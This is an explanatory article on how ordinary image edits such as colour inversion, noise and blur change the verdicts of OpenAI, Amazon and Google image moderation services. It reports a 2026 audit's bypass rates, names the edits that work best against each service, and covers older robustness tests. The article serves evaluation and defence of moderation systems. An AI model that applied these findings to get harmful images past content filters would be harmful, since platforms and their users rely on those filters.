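# Simple image edits and the failure of AI content moderation

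## What does an image moderation service decide, and what is a simple transformation?

Image moderation means checking the pictures people upload to a social network, marketplace, game or chat app for content that breaks the platform's rules, such as pornography, gore, depictions of self-harm or hate symbols. Large platforms receive too many uploads for staff to look at each one. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial products, gives further reasons for automating the first check: human review is expensive, reviewers struggle to apply rules consistently, and the work exposes them to harmful material.

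Many platforms use a commercial moderation service for the first check of an image. The platform sends the image through an API, which lets one company's program send requests to another's, and the service returns harm categories with scores, likelihoods or a yes/no flag. OpenAI, Amazon and Google each offer such a service. Ordinary photo-app edits, such as inverting the colours or adding grain, can change these services' answer from "unsafe" to "safe" even though a person can still see what the picture shows.

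### From upload to decision

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a street fight to a forum, and the forum sends it to a moderation service. The file arrives compressed, usually as a JPEG or PNG, so software first decodes it into a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. A phone photograph has millions of pixels, but most neural networks for images take a far smaller grid. The software therefore shrinks the picture, which discards fine detail, or in some designs cuts it into tiles. The model's vision encoder then condenses the pixels into a much shorter set of numbers, called features, and the last layers use these to compute a score for each harm category. A threshold converts the scores into a yes or no, and the forum removes the post, blurs it, queues it for a human reviewer or publishes it.

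Image classifiers are commonly designed this way, but outsiders can check only parts of the design in a commercial product. Alecci and colleagues note that Amazon and Google disclose too little about the architecture of their models for anyone to characterise them.

An image moderation service returns scores or labels, and the platform largely chooses the threshold and the action. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic blocking decision. In *detect-moderation-labels*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the example of a customer who filters out nudity but allows suggestive pictures. So "the service decided the image was safe" is shorthand for a result that also depends on how someone chose to act on the service's output. If an edit lowers a violence score from 0.81 to 0.78, a platform that acts at 0.5 still acts on the image, but one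 that acts at 0.8 no longer does.

### What the three services return

| | OpenAI omni-moderation | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | Overall flag, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 per category | Labels on up to three levels, each with a confidence from 0 to 100 | One of five likelihood bands per category |
| Sexual content in images | Yes | Yes, split by explicitness | Yes ("adult" and "racy") |
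| Violence in images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm in images | Yes, three categories | Yes, as a label under violence | No category of its own |
| Hate symbols in images | No | Yes | No category of its own |
| Drugs, alcohol, gambling in images | No | Yes | No category of its own |

OpenAI launched omni-moderation in September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes it as "built on GPT-4o", a general model that handles both text and images. The example in the company's current guide is a single frame from a war film, which the model gives a violence score above 0.8.

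The model has thirteen harm categories, but only six work on images: sexual, violence, graphic violence, self-harm, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions. The other seven work only on text: harassment, threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate, illicit advice, violent illicit advice, and sexual content involving minors. When a platform submits an image without text, the model returns a score of 0 for these seven categories. For sexual content involving minors, OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate image classifier, and it tells developers not to send suspected child abuse material to omni-moderation.

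That zero means that the model does not assess images for the category, so a photograph of a swastika flag gets the same 0 for hate as a photograph of a teapot. Alecci and colleagues submitted 11,605 memes from a hateful-memes dataset as plain images, and omni-moderation flagged 1,337 of them. If OpenAI's documentation is accurate, all of those flags must have been for sexual content, violence or self-harm, and none for hate.

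At launch OpenAI said that it was working to extend image support to more categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated June 2026, still lists the same six. Its accuracy table covers only text and gives no figures for images. The visible change this year is in how developers get moderation scores, which OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026) say can now come from the same request that generates a text. OpenAI also says that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies which depend on particular scores may need recalibration. This is in some tension with the launch announcement, which promised scores that would stay more consistent from one model to the next. Anyone who tests the service should record the date and the model version.

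Amazon Rekognition returns a list of labels rather than an overall verdict. According to AWS's *ModerationLabel*, each label has a name, a parent label, a level from 1 to 3 and a confidence score. A picture of an armed attack might be labelled "Violence", with "Graphic Violence" under it and "Weapon Violence" under that. Rekognition leaves out labels with a confidence below 50 unless the customer sets a different minimum, so an empty list means that no label reached the minimum. AWS (2024) added the third level in February 2024, along with 26 new labels and the ability to recognise animated and illustrated content.

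The mapping in AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* has ten top-level categories, and several of them (swimwear or underwear, alcohol, gambling) cover content that most platforms allow. Amazon leaves customers to choose which categories matter. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, the company closed two features, bulk image analysis and streaming video, to new customers on 30 April 2026 and did not change the availability of the others.

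Google's service gives the coarsest output of the three. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy), and the service rates each in bands from "very unlikely" through "possible" to "very likely". It gives no numerical score, so a platform can move its threshold only by a whole band. Two of the categories are not harms in the ordinary sense. "Medical" marks medical images. "Spoof", as Google Cloud defines it in an older software library, is the likelihood that someone altered a picture's canonical version to make it look funny or offensive. That definition fits memes and joke edits better than a photograph with added grain, so the category may not catch edits meant to evade moderation.

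To compare the three services, Alecci and colleagues had to reduce each answer to safe or unsafe. They used OpenAI's overall flag unchanged. They counted an image as unsafe for Amazon if Rekognition returned any label, and for Google if at least one category they considered was rated "likely" or "very likely". These choices are sensible, but they affect the results. If Rekognition downgrades an edited pornographic photograph from "Explicit" to "Swimwear or Underwear", the image still counts as caught in the audit, though a platform that blocks only "Explicit" would publish it. Conversely, a drop in Google's rating from "likely" to "possible" counts as a failure, though a cautious platform might send every image rated "possible" to a reviewer.

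### Conventional classifiers, foundation models and VLMs

A conventional classifier is a smaller model trained for one labelling task, such as detecting nudity. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about ten thousand annotated images, describes the typical design as a feature extractor followed by a "head" that assigns the image to a class. NudeNet, an open nudity detector, was trained from scratch on labelled images. Q16, another open classifier, takes features from CLIP, a network trained on a huge collection of captioned images, and checks whether they are closer to a learned "positive" or "negative" reference point. These models are limited to the harms in their training labels.

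A foundation model is a large network that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, including moderation. GPT-4o is one, and omni-moderation is adapted from it. Because such a network has already learned to recognise weapons, wounds, flags and handwriting, it needs less special training to judge a picture that combines them. CLIP is also a foundation model, and four of the five "conventional" classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested contain it. The old and new moderation systems therefore overlap, and comparing them may partly mean comparing different classifier heads on similar encoders.

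A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that takes images and text together and responds with text or scores. The operator can state the policy in words, and so can change a rule without retraining the model. Qu and colleagues asked three VLMs to classify images as safe or unsafe, and one version of the prompt included the definition of a harm category. The VLMs often replied in long sentences, so the researchers trained a small language model to sort the replies into "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain". Sorting the replies adds a step where errors can occur.

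Of the three commercial services, only omni-moderation is publicly stated to be based on a foundation model. Amazon's and Google's services may use either kind of model or a mixture.

### Simple transformations and optimised perturbations

A simple transformation is an ordinary image edit made without knowledge of the target model or optimisation against it. These edits fall into a few types.

- Noise changes scattered pixels at random. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel's values a little, like film grain; salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels fully black or white.
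- Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. In a box blur every neighbour counts equally, and in a Gaussian blur the nearer ones count for more.
- Colour changes leave shapes where they are. Greyscale conversion keeps only brightness, inversion produces a photographic negative, and a channel swap puts the red, green and blue values in each other's places.
- Geometric edits move the content: rotation, mirroring, cropping, stretching.
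- Overlays put something on top, such as a caption, a sticker, a logo or a pattern.
- Resizing changes the number of pixels, which forces software to invent or discard detail.
- Recompression saves the file again in a lossy format such as JPEG and leaves small blocky errors.

Several of these edits happen constantly without bad intent, as when people crop screenshots, add captions or forward pictures through apps that shrink and recompress them. A moderation service that fails on such edits will fail on innocent reposts as well as deliberate evasion.

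Alecci and colleagues tested seven edits from the first three families: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur and three colour changes. They did not test geometric edits, overlays, resizing or recompression, so the evidence on those comes from other work.

An optimised perturbation is a different thing, although the result can look much like faint noise. Here the attacker starts from a particular model $f$ and an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and computes a pixel change $\delta$ that makes the model's error as large as possible while every pixel moves by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

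$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

$L$ is the loss, the measure of error that developers use in training. The usual way to find $\delta$ is to calculate the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the error fastest. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service do not have. An attacker can instead compute the perturbation on a substitute model, and it sometimes works on the target too. But Alecci and colleagues cite earlier research in which such perturbations worked less well when the substitute differed from the target in training data, architecture or balance of classes. A simple transformation avoids this problem because nobody fits it to a model.

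Some cases are borderline. Someone who tries an edit at rising strengths and stops when the service returns "safe" is using feedback from the target, even if the edit itself is as crude as blur. Alecci and colleagues run an analysis of this sort on omni-moderation to find the weakest tested strength that changes each decision. This kind of search takes very little effort, but its results measure something different from the success rate of an edit that someone applies once, without feedback.

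### Bypass rate

The bypass rate is the share of images that a service first labels unsafe and then labels safe after an edit. Papers usually call it the attack success rate. If $f(x)$ is the service's decision on image $x$, and $T(x)$ is the same image after edit $T$, then

$$\text{bypass rate}(T) = \frac{\text{number of images with } f(x)=\text{unsafe and } f(T(x))=\text{safe}}{\text{number of images with } f(x)=\text{unsafe}}$$

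In the 2026 audit, Amazon Rekognition flagged 962 of 1,000 pornographic images. After colour inversion, 423 of those 962 (43.97%) passed.

That figure excludes the 38 images that Rekognition missed from the start. The bypass rate measures how stable a service's decisions are, not how good they were to begin with, so a service that flagged every image would score a perfect 0%. Alecci and colleagues deliberately used the service's own first answer as the baseline because the labels in public datasets do not always match a provider's policy. As a result, an edit that clears a wrongly flagged photo also counts as a bypass. This can hardly matter for a set of pornographic images, but it might for memes or borderline violence.

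The rate also counts all flips equally. A drop in confidence from 99 to 5 counts the same as a drop from 51 to 49, although a slightly lower threshold would still have flagged the second image.

### Similarity and recognisability

A strong enough edit defeats any classifier by destroying the picture, so a bypass is meaningful only if the content survives. To check this across thousands of images, Alecci and colleagues use MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), which Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik proposed in 2003. It compares the original and edited images window by window on local brightness, local contrast and the pattern of light and dark. It then repeatedly shrinks both images and compares them again, so that coarse shapes count as well as fine texture. The results are combined into one score, where 1 means identical. For each image and each adjustable edit, the audit keeps the strongest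 tested version that scores at or above a chosen threshold, so that different edits, such as blur and noise, meet the same minimum similarity.

But the score measures closeness to the original file, not whether a person can tell what the picture shows. Inverting the colours reverses the pattern of light and dark, so structural similarity collapses, yet most people can read a photographic negative. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees misaligns the windows, although no viewer would be confused. Errors in the other direction are worse for a safety test. A small black bar over the one explicit part of a picture leaves nearly every window untouched, so the score stays high even though the edit has removed what the service was supposed to find and "safe" would now be the correct answer.

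Alecci and colleagues do not apply the similarity limit to their three fixed colour edits, which is reasonable given how inversion affects the score. They state that people can still recognise the edited images. Few readers will doubt this for a negative or a greyscale copy, but it is less obvious for heavy noise at the looser similarity limits, and the audit reports no test with human viewers that would settle it.

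## How often do simple edits change a commercial service's decision?

Every edit that Alecci and colleagues tried in their July 2026 audit got some unsafe images past every service they tested, but the share that got through varied widely. Swapping the colour channels let fewer than 1% of flagged pornographic photographs through Google SafeSearch, while inverting the colours let 44% through Amazon Rekognition. The team, computer scientists at the universities of Luxembourg and Padua, sent about 600,000 requests in all to these two services and OpenAI's omni-moderation.

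### The images and the decision rules

The researchers compared the three providers only on pornography, because all three services cover it. They drew 1,000 pornographic images at random from LSPD, a research collection of more than 500,000 pornographic and harmless pictures. They had calculated that about 665 would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, and rounded up. Running every provider on every dataset would have cost too much, so the rest of the audit covers only omni-moderation, which is free. For that part, they added 3,010 images from the sexual, violence and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench, and the 11,605 memes of Hateful Memes, which Meta released for a competition on detecting hate in captioned pictures.

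The tests used 15,615 different pictures, so most of the 600,000 requests repeated a picture already sent to the same service, with a different edit or a different strength of blur or noise. Each bypass rate is based on fewer pictures, because it includes only those the service initially classified as unsafe. On LSPD, there were 912 such pictures for OpenAI, 962 for Amazon and 985 for Google. For OpenAI, there were 704 on UnsafeBench and 1,337 on Hateful Memes.

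The audit counts an answer as unsafe if OpenAI raises its overall flag, Amazon returns any label, or Google rates at least one category "likely" or higher. These rules make a bypass harder to achieve on some services than on others. An edited photograph bypasses Amazon only if it loses every label, even the one for swimwear. Google has two categories that can catch pornography, "adult" and "racy". If the audit considered both, which the researchers do not specify, either one is enough to keep the decision at unsafe. OpenAI's flag presumably depends on the single category "sexual" for most of these pictures.

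So if the rules favour anyone, they favour Amazon. However, Alecci and colleagues do not mention lowering Rekognition's default minimum confidence of 50, and a customer who lowered it might catch some of the photographs that came back with no labels.

Google's rule is equally debatable. A platform that acts on "possible" would have fewer bypasses than the audit reported, but also more false alarms. In a small test of SafeSearch, the company Human Protocol got a "possible" rating for violence on a harmless picture of a mouse.

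### Colour edits on pornographic photographs

Three of the seven edits (colour inversion, greyscale and the channel swap) have no strength setting. The table gives the bypass rates on LSPD and the number of images each percentage implies.

| Edit | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 43.97% (423 of 962) | 6.29% (62 of 985) | 8.11% (74 of 912) |
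| Greyscale | 1.77% (17 of 962) | 1.12% (11 of 985) | 4.17% (38 of 912) |
| Channel swap | 3.12% (30 of 962) | 0.81% (8 of 985) | 1.32% (12 of 912) |

Amazon's Rekognition lets through far more photographs after inversion than in any other result here. This may be because inversion swaps light and dark, which greyscale and the channel swap largely leave alone, but that is a guess based on only three edits. The loss of natural skin colour does not explain the result, because greyscale removes skin colour completely and lets through only 17 photographs, while the channel swap turns skin an unnatural hue and lets through 30.

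Google and OpenAI look close on inversion, and with 62 and 74 bypasses it is worth asking whether chance could account for the gap. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. For small percentages the Wilson interval works better than the simpler textbook formula. With $n$ flagged images, an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$, it runs between

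$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives 4.9% to 8.0% for Google and 6.5% to 10.1% for OpenAI. The two ranges share everything between 6.5% and 8.0%. (Amazon's runs from 40.9% to 47.1%, nowhere near either.)

Looking at the difference between two rates is safer than checking whether their intervals overlap, because intervals can overlap slightly even when a proper test finds a difference. OpenAI's rate is 1.8 points higher than Google's, with a 95% interval for the difference from 0.5 points lower to 4.2 points higher. The data are compatible both with no difference and with Google being noticeably more stable.

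This calculation treats the two groups of photographs as independent, though both services were given the same 1,000. A more precise test would compare the two services' decisions on each photograph. Alecci and colleagues say they have released their experimental files, so someone else may be able to run that test.

The order of the providers also depends on the edit. Greyscale hurts OpenAI's service more than either of the others, by a margin too large to put down to chance, while Amazon's does worst on the other two edits. A ranking based on colour inversion alone would therefore misrepresent at least one provider.

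A platform choosing a service should care at least as much about the unedited photographs that the service misses. Out of 1,000, OpenAI's service passed 88, Amazon's 38 and Google's 15. If all of these would still pass after inversion, which is plausible but which the audit does not test, 461 inverted photographs would reach the public with Amazon, 162 with OpenAI and 77 with Google.

On this count Google leads OpenAI by about two to one, and omni-moderation had classified 73 of the 85 extra photographs as safe before any edit. Some of those 73 may not be errors by OpenAI's standard. OpenAI defines the sexual category as content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", and a dataset's pornography labels may not follow that definition. Still, a buyer who compared only bypass rates would miss most of the gap.

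### Noise and blur

For the two kinds of noise and two kinds of blur, the bypass rate depends on the minimum similarity (MS-SSIM) that an edited image must keep. The researchers plot most of these results as curves and print exact figures for one case, salt-and-pepper noise with a similarity of at least 0.6:

- Amazon Rekognition: 45.53%
- Google SafeSearch: 31.68%
- OpenAI omni-moderation: 30.37%

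Google and OpenAI swap ranks here, but the gap between them is again too small to be meaningful (the intervals are roughly 29% to 35% and 27% to 33%). Both do much worse than on inversion. Google's service caught about 94% of the inverted photographs it had first flagged, but only 68% of the speckled ones. All three services miss more photographs as the similarity limit loosens and allows stronger noise or blur.

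How bad this is depends on what a picture with a similarity of 0.6 looks like, which is hard to tell from the number. The researchers did not test human viewers, and they understandably censored every example picture in the paper, so readers cannot judge the edited images. Most people can probably recognise pornography through a lot of speckle, so the worry is fairly mild for LSPD. It is more serious for memes. A caption takes up a small part of the picture, so blur can make it illegible without lowering the similarity score much, and a meme without its caption may be harmless.

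#### The weakest edit that works

Alecci and colleagues also looked for the lowest tested strength of each edit at which omni-moderation's decision changed to safe. They used the 912 LSPD photographs it had flagged, and this time they set no similarity limit.

| Edit | Decision changed at some tested strength | Never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 99.56% | 0.44% |
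| Gaussian blur | 89.14% | 10.86% |
| Box blur | 85.96% | 14.04% |

It would be a mistake to quote the 100% as a bypass rate. At the top of the range the noise may have destroyed the picture, in which case "safe" is a reasonable answer. Salt-and-pepper noise shows how much the limit matters: 99.56% without it, 30.37% with a similarity of at least 0.6. For most photographs, then, it took noise heavy enough to push the similarity below 0.6. (A few may have flipped at a weaker strength and then flipped back, since the 30.37% counts only the strongest version allowed.)

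The researchers put more weight on how strong an edit had to be to change the decision. For both kinds of noise, the median photograph flipped at around 0.4 of the tested range, and some flipped near the bottom of it. They conclude that low or moderate strengths are often enough. But "moderate" is relative to the maximum they chose to test. Every photograph had flipped under Gaussian noise by the end of the range, so doubling the maximum would have halved the median to about 0.2 without changing the strength at which any photograph flipped. The figure for blur leaves out the 11% to 14% of photographs that never flipped, which makes blur look somewhat more effective than it was.

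Some pornographic photographs score so close to the service's threshold that adding slight grain gets them past it, while others stay flagged even under the heaviest blur tested. An average bypass rate hides this variation, which matters to a platform because an uploader with many pictures needs only a few to get through.

### OpenAI's results on violence, self-harm and memes

Pornography turns out to be the easy case for omni-moderation. On both other datasets the same colour edits succeed far more often.

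| Edit | LSPD | UnsafeBench (three categories) | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Channel swap | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. The interval for inversion on UnsafeBench, 31% to 38%, is far from the interval for LSPD. The pattern is slightly different for blur and noise. Bypass rates for memes are already high under strict similarity limits, rates for UnsafeBench are more moderate, and rates for LSPD start low and rise steeply as the limit loosens.

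The channel swap is the most puzzling result, because its rate is about thirteen times higher on UnsafeBench than on LSPD. One possible explanation is that turning red into blue or green may disguise a wound but leave a naked body obvious. However, when Alecci and colleagues split UnsafeBench by category, violence had the lowest bypass rate across most similarity limits, followed by sexual content, while self-harm consistently had the highest. This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the category figures average over all the edits and could hide a strong effect of colour.

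A likelier explanation is that many of the UnsafeBench pictures and memes scored only just above the threshold before editing. LSPD consists of one obvious kind of picture, and omni-moderation flagged 91% of the sample. It flagged 23% of the UnsafeBench images and under 12% of the memes, and a set in which a service flags only a minority of images is likely to contain more doubtful cases. Omni-moderation returns a score for every category, which would make this easy to check, but the researchers report only flags.

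The self-harm result also needs caution because Alecci and colleagues do not say how many of the 704 flagged UnsafeBench images belong to each category. If only 50 were self-harm images, an observed rate of 40% would have an interval from about 28% to 54%. The categories also come from the dataset, while the decision is omni-moderation's overall flag. An image labeled self-harm in the dataset may have been flagged because of its violence score, in which case a changed decision would not show how well the service detects self-harm. The finding is a good reason to test self-harm images separately, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's self-harm detector is more fragile than its other detectors.

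#### What the memes measure

OpenAI's omni-moderation does not assess images for hate, and OpenAI still marked that category as text-only in late November. Yet the researchers present Hateful Memes as a test of content whose meaning depends on picture and caption together, and they count the bypass rates on that dataset as evidence that simple edits affect such content.

The 287 memes that passed after inversion had therefore stopped triggering the sexual, violence or self-harm categories. This instability matters to platforms that rely on those categories, but it has no bearing on hate detection. Oddly, the researchers dropped eight of UnsafeBench's eleven categories because omni-moderation does not cover them in images, but kept a dataset built around hate, which it does not cover in images either.

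### Flips that are not failures

Flips that correct a false alarm hardly affect the bypass rate on LSPD, but they may affect it on UnsafeBench, which contains safe images as well as unsafe ones. False alarms tend to have scores near the threshold, so they probably flip more easily than correct flags do. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 150 of omni-moderation's 704 flags on UnsafeBench were false alarms, and that inversion cleared 100 of them. The bypass rate on the harmful images would then be 144 out of 554, or 26%, instead of 35%.

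Alecci and colleagues could have kept the dataset's labels out of their main figures and still reported a separate rate for images both labeled unsafe in the dataset and flagged by the service. That rate would have excluded many of the false alarms.

A service might also change its answer with no edit at all, if its output varies between requests or the provider updates the model during a test. The audit reports no repeat queries of unchanged images, which would have measured this directly, but the results for the mildest edits give a rough upper limit. Each edit's rate already includes any random changes, so on LSPD these can hardly exceed the lowest rate for each provider: 0.8% for Google, 1.3% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Amazon. An edit that happened to raise the scores could hide slightly more. Chance variation of that size cannot explain the rates for inversion, which are 6% for Google and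 44% for Amazon.

The same reasoning is much less reassuring for UnsafeBench, where the lowest rate is 16%. It seems unlikely that a classifier would flip that many decisions at random, but the published figures do not rule it out. Random flips would show up in images near the threshold.

A service's decisions may also change over longer periods. Human Protocol ran the same kind of test on SafeSearch in 2025 and 2026, and reports that the service flagged a picture of a violent encounter in the first year but not in the second. One picture in a company blog post is weak evidence, but a tester who submitted the original image in one year and the edited image in the next could mistake such a change for the effect of the edit. Alecci and colleagues do not give the dates of their queries.

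### Since July 2026

As of late November 2026, OpenAI, Amazon and Google do not appear to have responded publicly to the audit, and nobody appears to have replicated it independently. The findings probably still apply to OpenAI's current service, at least, because OpenAI's *Changelog* lists no update to omni-moderation between July and late November. The only new moderation model it lists in that time is the classifier for child sexual abuse images, added on 16 November.

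A missing entry does not prove that nothing changed, and an image service can change without a new model. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a fault in how two of its general models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, encoded images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Nothing suggests that the fault affected omni-moderation, but a similar fix there could raise or lower every figure in the audit under the same model name.

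## Are foundation-model moderators more robust than the classifiers they replace?

Simple edits got unsafe images past omni-moderation, the only audited service known to run on a foundation model, as well as past Amazon's and Google's services. Omni-moderation could still be more robust than the older classifiers that such models replace, but there is little evidence, partly because early robustness tests of commercial image services mostly examined labels such as "cat" rather than moderation decisions.

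### Early tests of commercial labelling, 2017 to 2019

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran tested the demonstration website of Cloud Vision, the Google product that includes SafeSearch, in April 2017. They added increasing amounts of salt-and-pepper noise to 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection of labelled pictures, until the service returned completely different labels. This took an average noise density of 14.25%, and 35% was enough for every photograph. The service labelled a teapot "biology" and an airplane "bird". On 40 portraits, it stopped finding the face at an average density of 23.8%.

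The researchers define the noise separately for each of a pixel's three colour values. If each value changes independently, a density of 14.25% leaves about 37% of pixels with at least one wrong value. Alecci and colleagues describe their noise as replacing whole pixels, so the two studies' densities are not directly comparable.

Two years later Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, tested image classifiers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai on 100 cat pictures from ImageNet. They tried rotating the pictures, adding two kinds of noise, reducing them to grey or a single colour channel, and blending each with a second image. The "escape rate" of an edit is the share of pictures whose highest-scoring label was no longer "cat" afterwards.

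| Service | Unedited cats labelled correctly | Escape rate, simple edits | Escape rate, blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These rates appear to come from the most successful edit and setting for each service, so they show what a persistent attacker could achieve. A typical edit would achieve less. Blending came close to 100% when the cat contributed only a small share of the blended image. Goodman and Wei say a person can still make out the cat, but "cat" may not be the only right answer for such an image.

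Microsoft's service mislabelled 42 of the 100 cat images before they were edited, so an edit with no effect would have had an escape rate of 0.42. This inflates Microsoft's rates for mild edits but not its rate of 1.0, which means that all 58 correctly labelled images lost their label after editing.

#### Why a changed label is a looser test

A labelling service scores a very large number of labels, and the top one changes as soon as any rival overtakes it. If $s_k$ is the score for label $k$, an edit $T$ of a cat picture $x$ succeeds when

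$$s_{\text{cat}}(T(x)) < \max_{k \neq \text{cat}} s_k(T(x))$$

A moderation decision changes only when the score for the harm itself drops below the threshold $t$:

$$s_{\text{unsafe}}(T(x)) < t$$

Suppose an edit lowers "cat" from 0.96 to 0.90 and "whiskers" from 0.94 to 0.92. Goodman and Wei would count this as an escape because the top label changed, although a filter that blocked cats at 0.5 would still block the picture. If a harm score starts just above its threshold, an edit can instead get the picture past the filter without changing the top label. But for pictures that a service scores with confidence, changing the top label is usually much easier than changing the moderation decision.

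Hosseini and colleagues used a stricter criterion, requiring that none of the new labels relate to the original picture. For a photograph of a gazelle, the service first returned eight labels, including "mammal" and "antelope". With noise added, it returned "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". Losing every animal label is much closer to a moderation failure.

Tests with rotated images show how much the choice of measure matters. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) rotated 100 street scenes through a full circle in small steps and compared Google's labels with those for the upright images. Small rotations removed a few high-confidence labels, and large ones removed most of them. The paper's error measure treats a label as completely lost even if a near-synonym replaces it, as when "landmark" becomes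 "architecture". In its worked example, an image that kept five of its eight labels had an error of 36%.

Both studies devoted to Google's service warned that edits might get inappropriate pictures past a filter. This was a reasonable inference, but neither study tested SafeSearch's ratings, although Cloud Vision offered them alongside the labels. More direct evidence existed by then. Goodman and Wei cite a study by Kan Yuan and colleagues of altered pictures that real advertisers used to promote illicit services. It found that visible distortions could evade explicit-content detection while preserving the pictures' sexual appeal.

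The stability of a service's labels is a risky guide to the robustness of its moderation. Amazon had the most stable labels of the four companies in 2019, but its moderation decisions were by far the least stable under colour inversion in the 2026 audit. The two results don't contradict each other, because the edits differed and the tests were seven years apart, but they make the early label tests a poor baseline for judging today's moderators.

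### Old and new classifiers on the same images

UnsafeBench is a better place to look, because Qu and colleagues ran both kinds of moderator on one set of annotated images. They scored accuracy on unedited images with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

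A perfect classifier scores 1. The table covers four of the eleven harm categories. A dash means the classifier has no score for that category, usually because it does not cover it. SD_Filter is the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The last three rows are VLMs.

| Classifier | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | 0.648 | 0.483 | 0.533 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.426 | – | 0.292 |
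| SD_Filter | 0.785 | – | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.738 | – | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.550 | 0.590 | 0.210 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.615 | 0.333 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.738 | 0.590 | 0.423 |

Across all eleven categories, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 0.709, and the two open VLMs, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, scored 0.559 and 0.549. No conventional classifier covers all eleven, so none has an overall score.

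The VLMs' clearest advantage is that they cover more categories. Within a single category, the older models often do about as well. SD_Filter did slightly better than both open VLMs on sexual content, and Q16 beat GPT-4V on hate. Researchers commonly pair Q16 with NudeNet and treat an image as unsafe if either flags it. That pair scored 0.665 on the categories it covers. GPT-4V's overall score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording of the prompt, a source of variation that older classifiers don't have.

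The F1 score can also hide large differences in the kinds of errors moderators make. In the hate category, GPT-4V missed 14% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones, whereas Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. A moderator that flags so many safe images is likely to look stable when someone edits an unsafe one.

Qu and colleagues also ran a small test with visible changes. They made 153 variations of 17 unsafe photographs by redrawing them in an oil-painting style or laying them out as grids of smaller images. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16, all trained on real photographs, generally performed worse as the style grew stronger or the grid larger. Unfortunately, the researchers did not test the VLMs on these variations, so we can't compare old and new moderators on altered images whose content people still easily recognize.

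#### Robust accuracy

For the main robustness test, the researchers drew 500 images that a classifier had labelled correctly, altered them, and measured the share it still got right. They repeated this three times for each of seven classifiers. One alteration was random Gaussian noise. The other three were optimised perturbations, which use the model's gradient. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that raises the error, while PGD takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. DeepFool estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and pushes the image across it. No pixel value could change by more than 1% of its range.

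This test did not include GPT-4V because OpenAI does not release its gradients. As a result, there is no robustness score for the most accurate of the eight classifiers, which is also the one most closely related to GPT-4o, the model behind omni-moderation.

Each cell gives robust accuracy on real-world images first and on AI-generated images second.

| Classifier | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
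|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.497 / 0.313 | 0.002 / 0.001 | 0.170 / 0.115 | 0.417 / 0.357 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.707 / 0.474 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.321 / 0.157 | 0.507 / 0.408 |
| SD_Filter | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.353 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.047 / 0.069 | 0.413 / 0.355 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.603 / 0.451 | 0.001 / 0.000 | 0.423 / 0.325 | 0.507 / 0.444 |
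| NudeNet | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.092 / 0.082 | 0.299 / 0.290 |
| LLaVA (VLM) | 0.945 / 0.959 | 0.784 / 0.648 | 0.712 / 0.587 | 0.458 / 0.469 | 0.725 / 0.666 |
| InstructBLIP (VLM) | 0.995 / 0.999 | 0.621 / 0.648 | 0.472 / 0.565 | 0.163 / 0.324 | 0.563 / 0.634 |

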